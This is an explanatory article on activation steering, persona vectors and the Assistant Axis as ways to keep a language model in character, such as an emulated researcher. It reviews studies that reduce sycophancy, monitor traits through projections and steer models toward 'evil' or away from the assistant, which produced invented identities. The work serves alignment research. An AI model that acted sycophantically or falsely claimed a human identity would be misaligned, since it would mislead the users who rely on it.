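# Activation steering along persona directions to keep a simulated character stable

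## Simulated characters, drift and steering

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. Researchers use it, among other things, to keep a model in character. They find a pattern of activations associated with a trait or role. As the model generates text, they add that pattern, or strengthen it when it becomes too weak. This works fairly well for broad traits such as flattery, but it is much less clear whether it can keep a model close to one particular person over a long session.

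### Many characters, one default

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Many kinds of people wrote that text, so the model can continue a page in the voice of a pirate, a tax lawyer or a particular columnist. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the model plus the procedure that draws text from it, from the simulacra, which are the characters that appear when it runs. On this account, the simulator has no authentic voice of its own.

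Developers then add a phase called post-training, which teaches the model to play one particular character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe this character as the "AI Assistant", a helpful, honest and harmless conversational partner. Chatbots play this character by default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays the argument that post-training leaves the assistant underspecified, so patterns from the training text fill in the rest. Anyone who wants a different character can describe it in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The model then plays that character while retaining a trained tendency to play the assistant.

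### The emulated researcher

An emulated researcher is a language model set up to think and write as a particular researcher would. Part of the interest comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *project miri as a service*, a forum proposal, suggests training a model further on alignment writings and comparing the emulation's answers with the researcher's. *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, by johnswentworth, gives the argument in favour, which is that the simulation should do no worse than the researchers would have done and might run faster. The post's ideal is a researcher working in a stable environment for a long time, but it doubts that text prediction gets anywhere near this, because useful research is by its nature unlike what the person has already written.

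A simulated researcher needs to stay in character because research takes many steps. One reason to emulate a particular person is to get that person's assumptions and objections. If these fade by the fiftieth exchange, the later work comes from a different character under the researcher's name. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a usability test on a simulated student is meaningless once the supposed beginner starts answering like an expert.

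An emulation can fail by turning into the generic assistant. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a case that arose by accident. "Paul", an always-on personal agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one day began to treat Paul as somebody else. The software was sending the model the description of Paul only on the first turn of each session, so later turns ran without it, although the model could still see the conversation. In a reconstruction of this set-up, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of 20 in which the software sent the description on every turn. Contradicting the agent sometimes restored ordinary conversation. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, and most of the others said they were Claude. All 17 controls answered as Paul. A missing prompt is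 a cruder cause of failure than a long conversation, so the case shows what a character turns into when it loses its description, but provides little evidence about how soon characters fail in normal use.

A simulated character can also fail by turning into a different character. Lu and colleagues caused this deliberately by steering models' activations away from the assistant. When prompted to be an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen 3 32B normally described itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When prompted to be a debugger, it said its name was Alex Carter and claimed a decade of experience, and under stronger steering it talked of praying to the god of code. For an emulated researcher, this is arguably worse than reverting to the assistant, because a plausible but wrong character is harder to spot than a sentence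 beginning "I am a large language model". Steering a model away from the assistant to prevent that reversion can also turn it into a different character if the steering is too strong.

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from the character it should hold as a session goes on. Much of the literature uses the term for drift away from the assistant, the character that companies ship, but a model emulating a researcher more often drifts toward the assistant. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) define drift as a change in the observable manner of the replies relative to matched contexts, without assuming a persistent self behind them. They took snapshots of a coding session of 9,643 agent steps and asked unrelated questions in copies of it, such as which programming language the model liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after filler text of equal length.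 Of 23 models, 17 moved at least 0.30 points away from the assistant's manner on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift was often present at the earliest snapshot, so drift need not be gradual.

Drift is also easy to miss. Leins and colleagues cite work in which models kept to a persona when asked about it directly but lost it in free conversation. In Paul's case, the conversation looked normal but the answer to a direct question was wrong. Testing with only direct questions or only conversation would have missed one of these failures.

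### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the tokens before it. To do this, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which in a model of this size is a list of several thousand numbers.

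The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state before layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. No layer replaces the state. It puts its result on top of what is already there, and the final state is the sum of the token's starting values and every layer's contribution. This is why steering is possible at all: a vector that someone adds at layer 40 becomes part of the sum, and the remaining layers read it along with everything else.

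A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions, where the same arithmetic works. A direction is a fixed vector in this space along which some property of the output varies, such as bluntness. Researchers usually find one by taking the average activation when the output has the property and subtracting the average when it doesn't.

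Suppose, then, that an activation has only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and that the direction for bluntness is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. This is a unit vector, meaning that its length is 1 ($0.36 + 0.64 = 1$). The projection of $h$ on $v$ is how far the activation extends along the direction, and a dot product gives it:

$$\langle h, v \rangle = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$$

Subtracting $2.0 \times v$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. This remainder has zero projection on $v$, so in this toy case it holds everything about the token except bluntness. Computing a projection changes nothing in the model, which makes it useful for measurement.

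### The steering step

Additive steering changes the activation itself. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual form:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, the number that sets how strong the push is and which way it goes. With $\alpha = 3$ the example becomes

$$(2, 1) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)$$

The projection is now 5.0, which is 3 more than before, and the remainder is still $(0.8, -0.6)$. With $\alpha = -3$ the activation moves to $(0.2, -1.4)$ and the projection falls to $-1.0$, which should make the text less blunt. The model's later layers then process the changed activation, and the same addition happens again at each new token. *VIAS* (2026) notes that this takes far less computation than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), because the weights do not change.

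The shift is the same size wherever the activation started, so a token whose projection was already 7 moves to 10, whether or not it needed correcting.

Directions can also overlap. Let $w = (1, 0)$ stand for confidence. Steering along the bluntness direction $v$ raises the projection of $h$ on $w$ from 2 to 3.8, although it was meant to change only bluntness. Cosine similarity measures this overlap. It is 1 for two directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposites. For $v$ and $w$ it is 0.6, so each unit of push along $v$ also adds 0.6 units of confidence. A character has many traits, and few of their directions are likely to be exactly perpendicular.

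Coefficients from different experiments are also hard to compare. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the length of activations grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so a steering vector that overwhelms the activations in an early layer may have little effect in a late one. Lu and colleagues partly solved this problem by scaling their steering vectors to the average length of activations at the chosen layer.

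Activation steering requires access to the model's internals while it runs. Companies that sell access to closed models normally return only text, so outsiders cannot steer those models this way. Most public experiments therefore use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to run. Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025, and results may not carry over to newer models. Prompting and fine-tuning are alternatives to steering. Prompting needs no special access, and Lambert cites evidence that fine-tuning on personality data is more robust than prompting and also outperforms steering.

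### Style, traits and conclusions

A model can resemble a person in several ways, and in practice it can do so in one way without the others. It can sound like them, using their vocabulary and sentence rhythm. It can show their traits, such as caution or a taste for formal argument. It can also reach the conclusions they would reach on problems that are new to them.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's narratives with those of models imitating them. Richer profiles improved what the models' narratives conveyed about the person but did not bring the writing style closer to the person's own. The models also named fewer specific people, places and things than the humans did.

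A simulated character can keep its traits while its decisions remain those of the underlying model. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) froze 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. In interviews during the story, the characters kept their traits, knowledge and relationships, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. The experimenters then compared the characters' choices at 3,846 decision points with what the model did when given only the facts of the situation and no persona. The persona changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one in five choices. In about three in four, the model's default already fit the persona, and where the two differed, the model was more cautious. A character's interview score did not predict how much its persona changed its choices. An emulated researcher could likewise describe a taste for bold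 research well but keep proposing safe projects.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about conclusions in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*. They collected the papers of 217 AI researchers, gave models a researcher's earlier work and asked for the reasoning, from background to solution, behind papers on that researcher's latest topic. Three doctoral students rated outputs for 100 papers per method. They judged that GPT-5.1 successfully transferred the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases and Qwen-3-235B in none. When the models could draw on the researcher's papers from the new topic, the figures were 4% and 1%. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, but the success rates are so low that it would take much more disagreement to change the overall result.

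*MirrorMind* (2025), which builds agents to answer as individual scientists, uses an easier test. For each of 200 authors, the agent sees recent papers and picks which of ten candidate papers the author wrote next. The agent may be able to pick correctly by knowing little more than the author's subject.

Gu and colleagues also show that a model can get better at imitating a researcher's style while getting worse at imitating their reasoning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on all the researchers together, with a profile to identify each one, its word overlap with the real papers rose from 22.1 to 28.0 on a standard measure, but its score for following the researcher's patterns of reasoning fell from 3.00 to 2.72 out of 5. A steering experiment that scores only voice or traits could miss such a loss.

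## Persona vectors for single traits

A persona vector is a direction for one character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. It needs only a plain-language description of the trait, from which a largely automatic procedure produces the vector. Researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait, to steer a running model toward or away from it, or to keep a model from acquiring it in training.

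### Making the vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for a set of economic games. They first briefly described altruistic answers as ones that put benefits to other people first, often to the speaker's disadvantage, and expect nothing back. They then wrote five instructions for a model to show the trait and five for it to show the opposite. One pair contrasts giving without reward with reciprocity and fair exchange. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, and combined each dilemma with each instruction to make 500 prompts.

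Models do not always follow such instructions, so a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and its opposite scored below 50. Some versions of this filter also discard incoherent answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied both checks to OLMo-3 7B at successive points in pretraining. After about 4 billion tokens, the answers meant to be "evil" were incoherent. After 8 billion, they were coherent but not evil, so neither point yielded a vector.

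The next step is to run the model on the surviving answers and record its activations. For each answer, researchers average the activation at a given layer over all the answer's tokens. They then average over the answers that show the trait, do the same for those that don't, and subtract. Lambert writes this as

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

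where $S^+$ is the set of answers with the trait, $S^-$ the set without it, and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ the average activation of answer $i$ at layer $\ell$. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that two altruistic answers average $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$, and that two selfish ones average $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. The group averages are $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the persona vector is $(2, 1)$. Both groups answer the same questions, so most of what comes from the subject matter cancels out. Whatever differs systematically between the groups stays in, which includes the trait but also anything that tends to come with it, such as a warmer tone.

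The effect of a steering coefficient depends on the length of the vector. With the raw difference, a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the full average difference between the two groups. Other researchers first shrink the vector to length 1, so they need much larger coefficients. That is why a coefficient of 3 is a strong push in the games, while the sycophancy study described below uses 200 and 2,000.

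The procedure gives one vector per layer. To choose among them, researchers steer at several layers and strengths and keep the layer with the largest effect. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran this search for 53 traits in two models. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so a layer number does not carry over from one model to another. For Qwen3-8B, the search took nearly ten hours per trait on one graphics processor.

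The same search showed which traits a vector can change. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including curiosity and resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The largest gains came on traits that the assistant normally lacks, such as exaggeration, hallucination (stating made-up things as fact) and sycophancy. Because the default assistant already scores high for curiosity, a curiosity vector can do little to help it emulate a particular curious researcher. A vector for bluntness might do more, since impoliteness was among the five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B.

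Some traits were "intractable", in some cases because the model would not produce the examples needed to compute a vector. For instance, gpt-oss-20b refused when the instruction contained the word "evil", so there were no examples to average. Zeng and colleagues then took the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model, whose "evil" score rose as high as 62. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for the trait.

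### Watching the projection

To monitor a trait, an operator projects the model's activation onto the persona vector. Lambert describes doing this at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply. A high projection predicts that the reply will show the trait. Someone running an emulated researcher could in principle check for sycophancy before every reply and intervene only when the projection is too high.

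The projection works well when the prompt spells out the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used system prompts that asked for a trait at five different levels, and the projections rose roughly linearly with the level, although the relationship was notably weak for hallucination. Reading a character from its speech is harder. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) took dialogue from 877 characters, with almost no explicit trait words, and measured how closely the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B matched each of 385 trait directions. The correlation with existing personality ratings was positive for 95% of characters, but the median was 0.328, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. The directions capture some information about the speaker, but probably not enough to distinguish two similar characters, such as two careful, sceptical researchers.

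The meaning of a direction can also change over a long session. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They replayed a role-play in which a chatbot talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god, and tested the direction again as the conversation went on. The direction still worked for basic science questions, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, with true answers now lying toward the "false" end. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

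Lampinen and colleagues studied factuality and ethics, so they did not show that a sycophancy vector would reverse in the same way. But they think the cause may be that the model is taking on a role, and a model emulating a researcher does that for the whole session. Most steering experiments would not detect the problem. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, notes that researchers calibrate additive steering almost entirely on single exchanges, although models increasingly work as agents, using tools over many steps. An operator who relies on a projection should occasionally check it against what the character is writing.

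### Steering in economic games

A judge that reads a model's answers can easily detect that steering with a persona vector has changed the wording. Sun and Zhang tested whether steering also changes the model's decisions by having Qwen 2.5-7B play games with money at stake.

In the Dictator Game, the model receives \$100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, and then both get nothing. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player \$100 and decides how much to pay back. The other three games were a trust game, an overfishing game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each answer, Sun and Zhang recorded a judge's altruism score, the projection at layer 20, and the model's choice.

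They began with prompts alone. Altruistic instructions raised both the judge's scores and the projections, and the model gave more. Selfish instructions produced scores and projections much like those with no instruction. The model may be selfish by default in these games, or the vector may track altruism but not selfishness, which would then lie along some other direction.

Steering toward altruism raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from \$15 without steering to \$55 at a coefficient of 3. The reasoning also changed, with the word "kind" appearing about once per answer at that strength and almost never without steering. Steering away from altruism worked much less well. Offers fell slightly as the coefficient dropped to −2, but at more negative values they rose again in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Sun and Zhang mostly kept to coefficients between −3 and 3 because stronger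 steering made the text less coherent.

What the model wrote and what it chose did not always change together, however. In the Apology Game, the judge's altruism score tripled as the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, while the payment grew by only half. With a second vector, for forgiveness, the judge rated the steered answers as more forgiving in every game, but in several games the choices became less forgiving. One was a Trust Game, in which any money the model sends is tripled and the partner decides how much to return. The partner had kept everything the last time. Under strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent around \$30 as a cautious first gesture. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the partner and discuss what it might gain, and it sent more.

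A character that must not yield to its user could fail in the same way. For example, an emulated researcher steered toward firmness might tell the user "I stand by my objection" and then rewrite the plan as the user wanted. A judge scoring the text for firmness might well give it high marks. The better test is to record whether the character kept its estimate or recommendation after the user pushed back without offering a new argument.

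Sun and Zhang also made separate vectors for the model's expectations of others, which changed its predictions about the other player more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did. A vector for a researcher's own caution may therefore do little to reproduce how much that researcher trusts other people's results.

The study tested only one small model, mostly in isolated games against anonymous partners. GPT-4.1-mini filtered the answers used to build the vectors, scored the steered answers and extracted the decisions, so any bias it has could affect all three steps. Such bias is less likely to explain the gap between the model's rhetoric and its choices, since the choices are mostly plain dollar amounts.

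### Ready-made vectors against sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to the user more directly in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, by examining whether reducing sycophancy requires a vector made for that purpose. Lu and colleagues had already published vectors for 275 roles, none built from sycophancy data. Kelkar and colleagues used three critical roles from this set (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three agreeable ones (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). Each vector was the difference between the model's activations in that role and its activations as the default assistant, scaled to length 1.

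For comparison, the researchers built a targeted vector from about 2,000 questions that each had a sycophantic and an honest answer. It resembles a persona vector but was made with an older method that reads activations at a single token. The study did not include a sycophancy vector made with Chen and colleagues' procedure. As a control, the researchers used ten vectors in random directions. If steering by the same amount in a random direction reduces sycophancy as well, the direction does not explain the effect.

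The test used 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion, and the model picks between two answers, one of which matches it. Every question appeared with the answers in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B had a strong habit of choosing option A. The main measure was

$$s = \log p(\text{agreeing answer}) - \log p(\text{other answer})$$

which is positive when the model prefers to agree. Kelkar and colleagues chose the steering strengths on one half of the questions and measured the effects on the other half, repeating this with three different random seeds. A few test questions had also served for tuning under another seed.

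| | Gemma 2 27B: $s$ | Gemma 2 27B: agreement rate | Qwen 3 32B: $s$ | Qwen 3 32B: agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level without steering | 1.01 | 59.7% | 3.00 | 84% |
| Change with targeted vector | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Change with Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Change with Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
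| Change with Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Mean change with random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

On average, the three critical roles achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in $s$ on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Qwen's odds in favour of the agreeing answer fell from about 20 to 1 to about 3 to 1, which still favours agreement. Even with the Skeptic vector, Qwen gave the agreeing answer in roughly two thirds of cases. The Judge vector lowered Qwen's odds almost as much but seldom changed the answer.

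The Qwen result is less impressive when compared with the random vectors. On Gemma, the random vectors had almost no effect, and the critical roles lay 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond their mean. On Qwen, the random vectors also reduced $s$, and their effects varied so much that the critical roles lay only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the mean. The targeted vector did no better than the critical roles by this measure. Some of Qwen's apparent scepticism may just be a disruption of its habit of agreeing. An experimenter who steers an emulated researcher and finds it less compliant would need the same control before attributing the change to the vector.

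The role names were also a poor guide to the effects of steering. Steering toward the agreeable roles did not reliably increase sycophancy. Two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced it on both models, but the direction chosen by tuning was *toward* them on Gemma and *away* from them on Qwen. Steering toward "scientist" may therefore not make an emulated scientist harder to sway, and needs to be tested on the model in question. The role vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17, so different directions can affect the same behaviour.

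Kelkar and colleagues tested whether steering made Qwen disagree with everything, which would be no more useful than always giving in. They gave it eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, three cases remained unclear. An AI reviewer that knew which vector was in use graded the answers, many of which were cut short. The claims were also simple, such as whether water is an element, and telling a good objection from a bad one in a research discussion is much harder. The main test had the user state an opinion only once, so it doesn't show whether the character would give in to a user who keeps pressing for twenty turns.

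### Steering during training

A persona vector can also help during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on a researcher's papers and conversations may teach it unwanted habits, such as sycophancy from a set of polite emails. Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, in which the trainer adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait to the activations throughout fine-tuning, then removes it before anyone uses the model. The idea is that the vector already supplies the trait, so the weights do not have to change to produce it.

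In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) examined how this works by training Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of malicious advice. Without the vector, the model's "evil" score reached 91.7 out of 100. Adding the vector lowered the score to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. The effect depended heavily on the vector's direction. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

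Their explanation turns on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. If $\epsilon$ is the strength of the added vector $v$, the loss $L$ changes with $\epsilon$ as

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{h_t} L, v \rangle$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $\nabla_{h_t} L$ shows how the loss responds to small changes in it. When the sum is negative, more of the trait would improve the predictions, so training pushes the model toward it. When the sum is positive, the activations already contain more of the trait than the text calls for, and training pushes back. For the malicious text, the loss was lowest at a strength of about 0.75. At strength 2, training was therefore pressing against the trait. Once Grant and colleagues removed the vector, the model's activations lay further from "evil" than they had before any fine-tuning.

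To check that this pressure has real effects, they forced it to point away from the trait during training, without adding any vector. After one pass through the data, the "evil" score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 in normal training. But when they removed the pressure along this direction entirely, the score was still 89.6. The model evidently has other ways to learn the trait, so the explanation is incomplete.

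Preventative steering can also block things the trainer wants. In one version of the experiment, the malicious answers were all in capital letters. Without steering, the model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, but with steering at strength 2 it wrote only 50.8% that way. Similarly, if a model is trained on a researcher's papers, a vector that keeps out deference might also keep out some of the researcher's style. The method barely worked for hallucination on this model, lowering the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

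Chen and Arditi (2025), in *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, got better results on a task closer to emulation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning new facts can make a model more likely to hallucinate, so they used the hallucination vector to counter this. The model got about 6% of the new facts right before training and 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they steered during training, hallucination stayed at its original level and accuracy was 79%. When they steered the finished model strongly enough to get the same reduction in hallucination, accuracy was only 37%. This is a strong argument for steering during training if an emulation has to remember what its researcher wrote.

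Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that preventative steering had a more limited effect. They fine-tuned three models on text that displayed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy was still 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, 60% on Qwen2.5-7B and 76% on Qwen2.5-14B. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed, but the models' refusals of harmful requests did. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on plain facts, whereas Tang and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on text full of the trait. Either difference could explain the gap, but neither study tested them separately.

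The same tool can teach a trait instead of keeping it out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They gave Qwen3-4B questions in which the user insisted on a wrong answer. The model got only 23.6% right, and for many questions every answer gave in, leaving no better one to reinforce. They therefore generated answers to each question at several steering strengths, which produced some that held out, and trained the unsteered model on the results. Its accuracy rose to 64.2% without steering. This is the most direct evidence here that steering can help make a model resist its user. However, the method relied on questions with known answers, and disagreements between a researcher and a colleague often have no known answer to train on.

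## The Assistant Axis and how drift is measured

A persona vector tracks one trait, but a character that drifts can change in many traits at once. Lu and colleagues therefore compared whole characters. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as they played hundreds of roles, and found a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, that separates the default assistant from the average role. A model's position along this axis is a single number that measures how assistant-like the model is at a given moment, and persona drift shows up as a change in that number.

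### Role vectors

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from ordinary occupations such as editor and consultant to stranger characters such as ghost, hive and leviathan. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and a shared set of 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each of the five prompts gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers collected another 1,200 answers from the default assistant, using four plain system prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and one run with no system prompt.

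As with persona vectors, a second language model, here GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers. It labeled an answer "fully role-playing" if the model never mentioned being an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if the model still called itself an AI but had some attributes of the role. The researchers discarded all other answers. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, usually at the model's middle layer, to get role vectors. They averaged the two kinds of answer separately and required at least ten answers for each vector, so one role could have two vectors ("fully robot" and "somewhat robot") or none. This left 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

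A persona vector is the difference between two averages, whereas a role vector is a single average, so it includes everything the model's answers have in common, such as being in English. To see what is distinctive about a role, one has to subtract a baseline from its vector, such as the average of all the role vectors.

### Persona space

Lu and colleagues did this subtraction and then ran a principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called components, and Lu and colleagues call the space they span "persona space."

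The first component was nearly the same in all three models, and the correlation between the roles' positions on it was above 0.92 for any two models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the end of the range that the roles covered, whereas on the next nine components it was at least 27% from either end. The researchers therefore read the first component as a measure of similarity to the assistant.

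The later components are less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. The third seems to separate empathetic from blunt roles in Qwen and solitary from sociable ones in Gemma, though the researchers put question marks on both labels. Differences like these would matter a great deal in telling one researcher from another, but they carry over least well between models.

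The study found that just 4 persona components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama account for 70% of the variation between role vectors. But across 18,777 assistant replies from ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model.

The figures differ because they are shares of different totals. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers, the first depending on the character and the second on the topic. All the roles answer the same 240 questions, so averaging makes the second number nearly equal for every role, and nearly all the variation between role vectors is in the first. In ordinary chat, the topic changes with every conversation while the character hardly changes. If the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, the character direction accounts for only 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the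 total. Lu and colleagues think that most of the remaining variation in chat reflects the content and syntax of the replies. Some of the 19.4% to 33.6% may also come from the topic, since a change of topic can move an activation along a persona component.

The 70% figure means that a few components can roughly place one stock character among several hundred others, not that they can describe a person. The list includes a generic "researcher" but no individual researchers, and components that separate a researcher from a pirate may not separate two careful researchers who disagree about everything. The other 30% of the variation between roles also lies outside these components. Lu and colleagues say that their set of roles is probably incomplete and that they leave richer profiles of preferences and values to future work.

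### Defining the axis

The Assistant Axis itself does not depend on the principal component analysis. At each layer $\ell$, it is

$$a_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar{h}_\ell^{\,(r)}$$

where $\bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{default}}$ is the average activation of the default assistant, $\bar{h}_\ell^{\,(r)}$ is the role vector for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles with a "fully role-playing" vector. The axis points from the average role toward the assistant, so a higher projection means a more assistant-like activation.

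The cosine similarity between the Assistant Axis and the first component is above 0.60 at every layer of the three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. This is a strong match, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. But a cosine of 0.71 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are not interchangeable. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three main models, the assistant was not at either end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference of averages when repeating the work on other models. They called the axis the "leading component" of persona space in their original abstract, but dropped that description from the abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference.

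The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from the assistant but not which character it has moved toward. This makes it harder to monitor an emulated researcher, because "researcher" is one of the roles closest to the assistant. A model could stop playing the researcher and go back to being the assistant with only a small change in its projection onto the axis, or turn into a different scientist with no change. To detect either change, an operator would also have to measure how close the activations are to those of the intended character.

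### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues used two tests to check whether the axis already exists in a base model, meaning a model before post-training. If it does, post-training did not create the axis from nothing.

They first fed the post-trained Gemma's answers to its base model, recorded the activations and repeated the analysis. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the assistant again sat at one end of the first component. Because the base model was only reading these answers, the result shows that its activations differ between assistant-like and other text, but not that it has an assistant character of its own.

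In another test, the researchers took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. When steered toward the assistant, the models wrote more speakers with supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful and, in Llama, less often as creative or curious.

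Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the training text, and that associations such as being an AI come later. This fits with "researcher" sitting near the assistant end. It also suggests that pushing a model toward the assistant might make an emulated researcher more agreeable and, in some models, less curious, though they did not test this on a named person.

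### Four kinds of conversation

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had each of the three models talk to a simulated user. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in some conversations, so that the results would not depend on one model's habits. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like emotional support, and the philosophy of AI. Each domain had five invented users with 20 topics each, for 100 conversations per domain for every pairing of a tested model with a model playing the user. In one coding conversation, a student needs help with a sampling algorithm for physics homework. In one therapy conversation, a graduate student wants to know why minor feedback from an advisor feels like a threat.

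The models got no system prompt, so they started as the default assistant. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns. For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of the model's replies across conversations and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

The projection stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations, drifting only slightly, but ended up much lower in therapy and philosophy. This pattern broadly held for all three models and all three simulated users, though Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because some users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophy. Using the first principal component instead of the axis gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on how the researchers defined the contrast between assistant and role.

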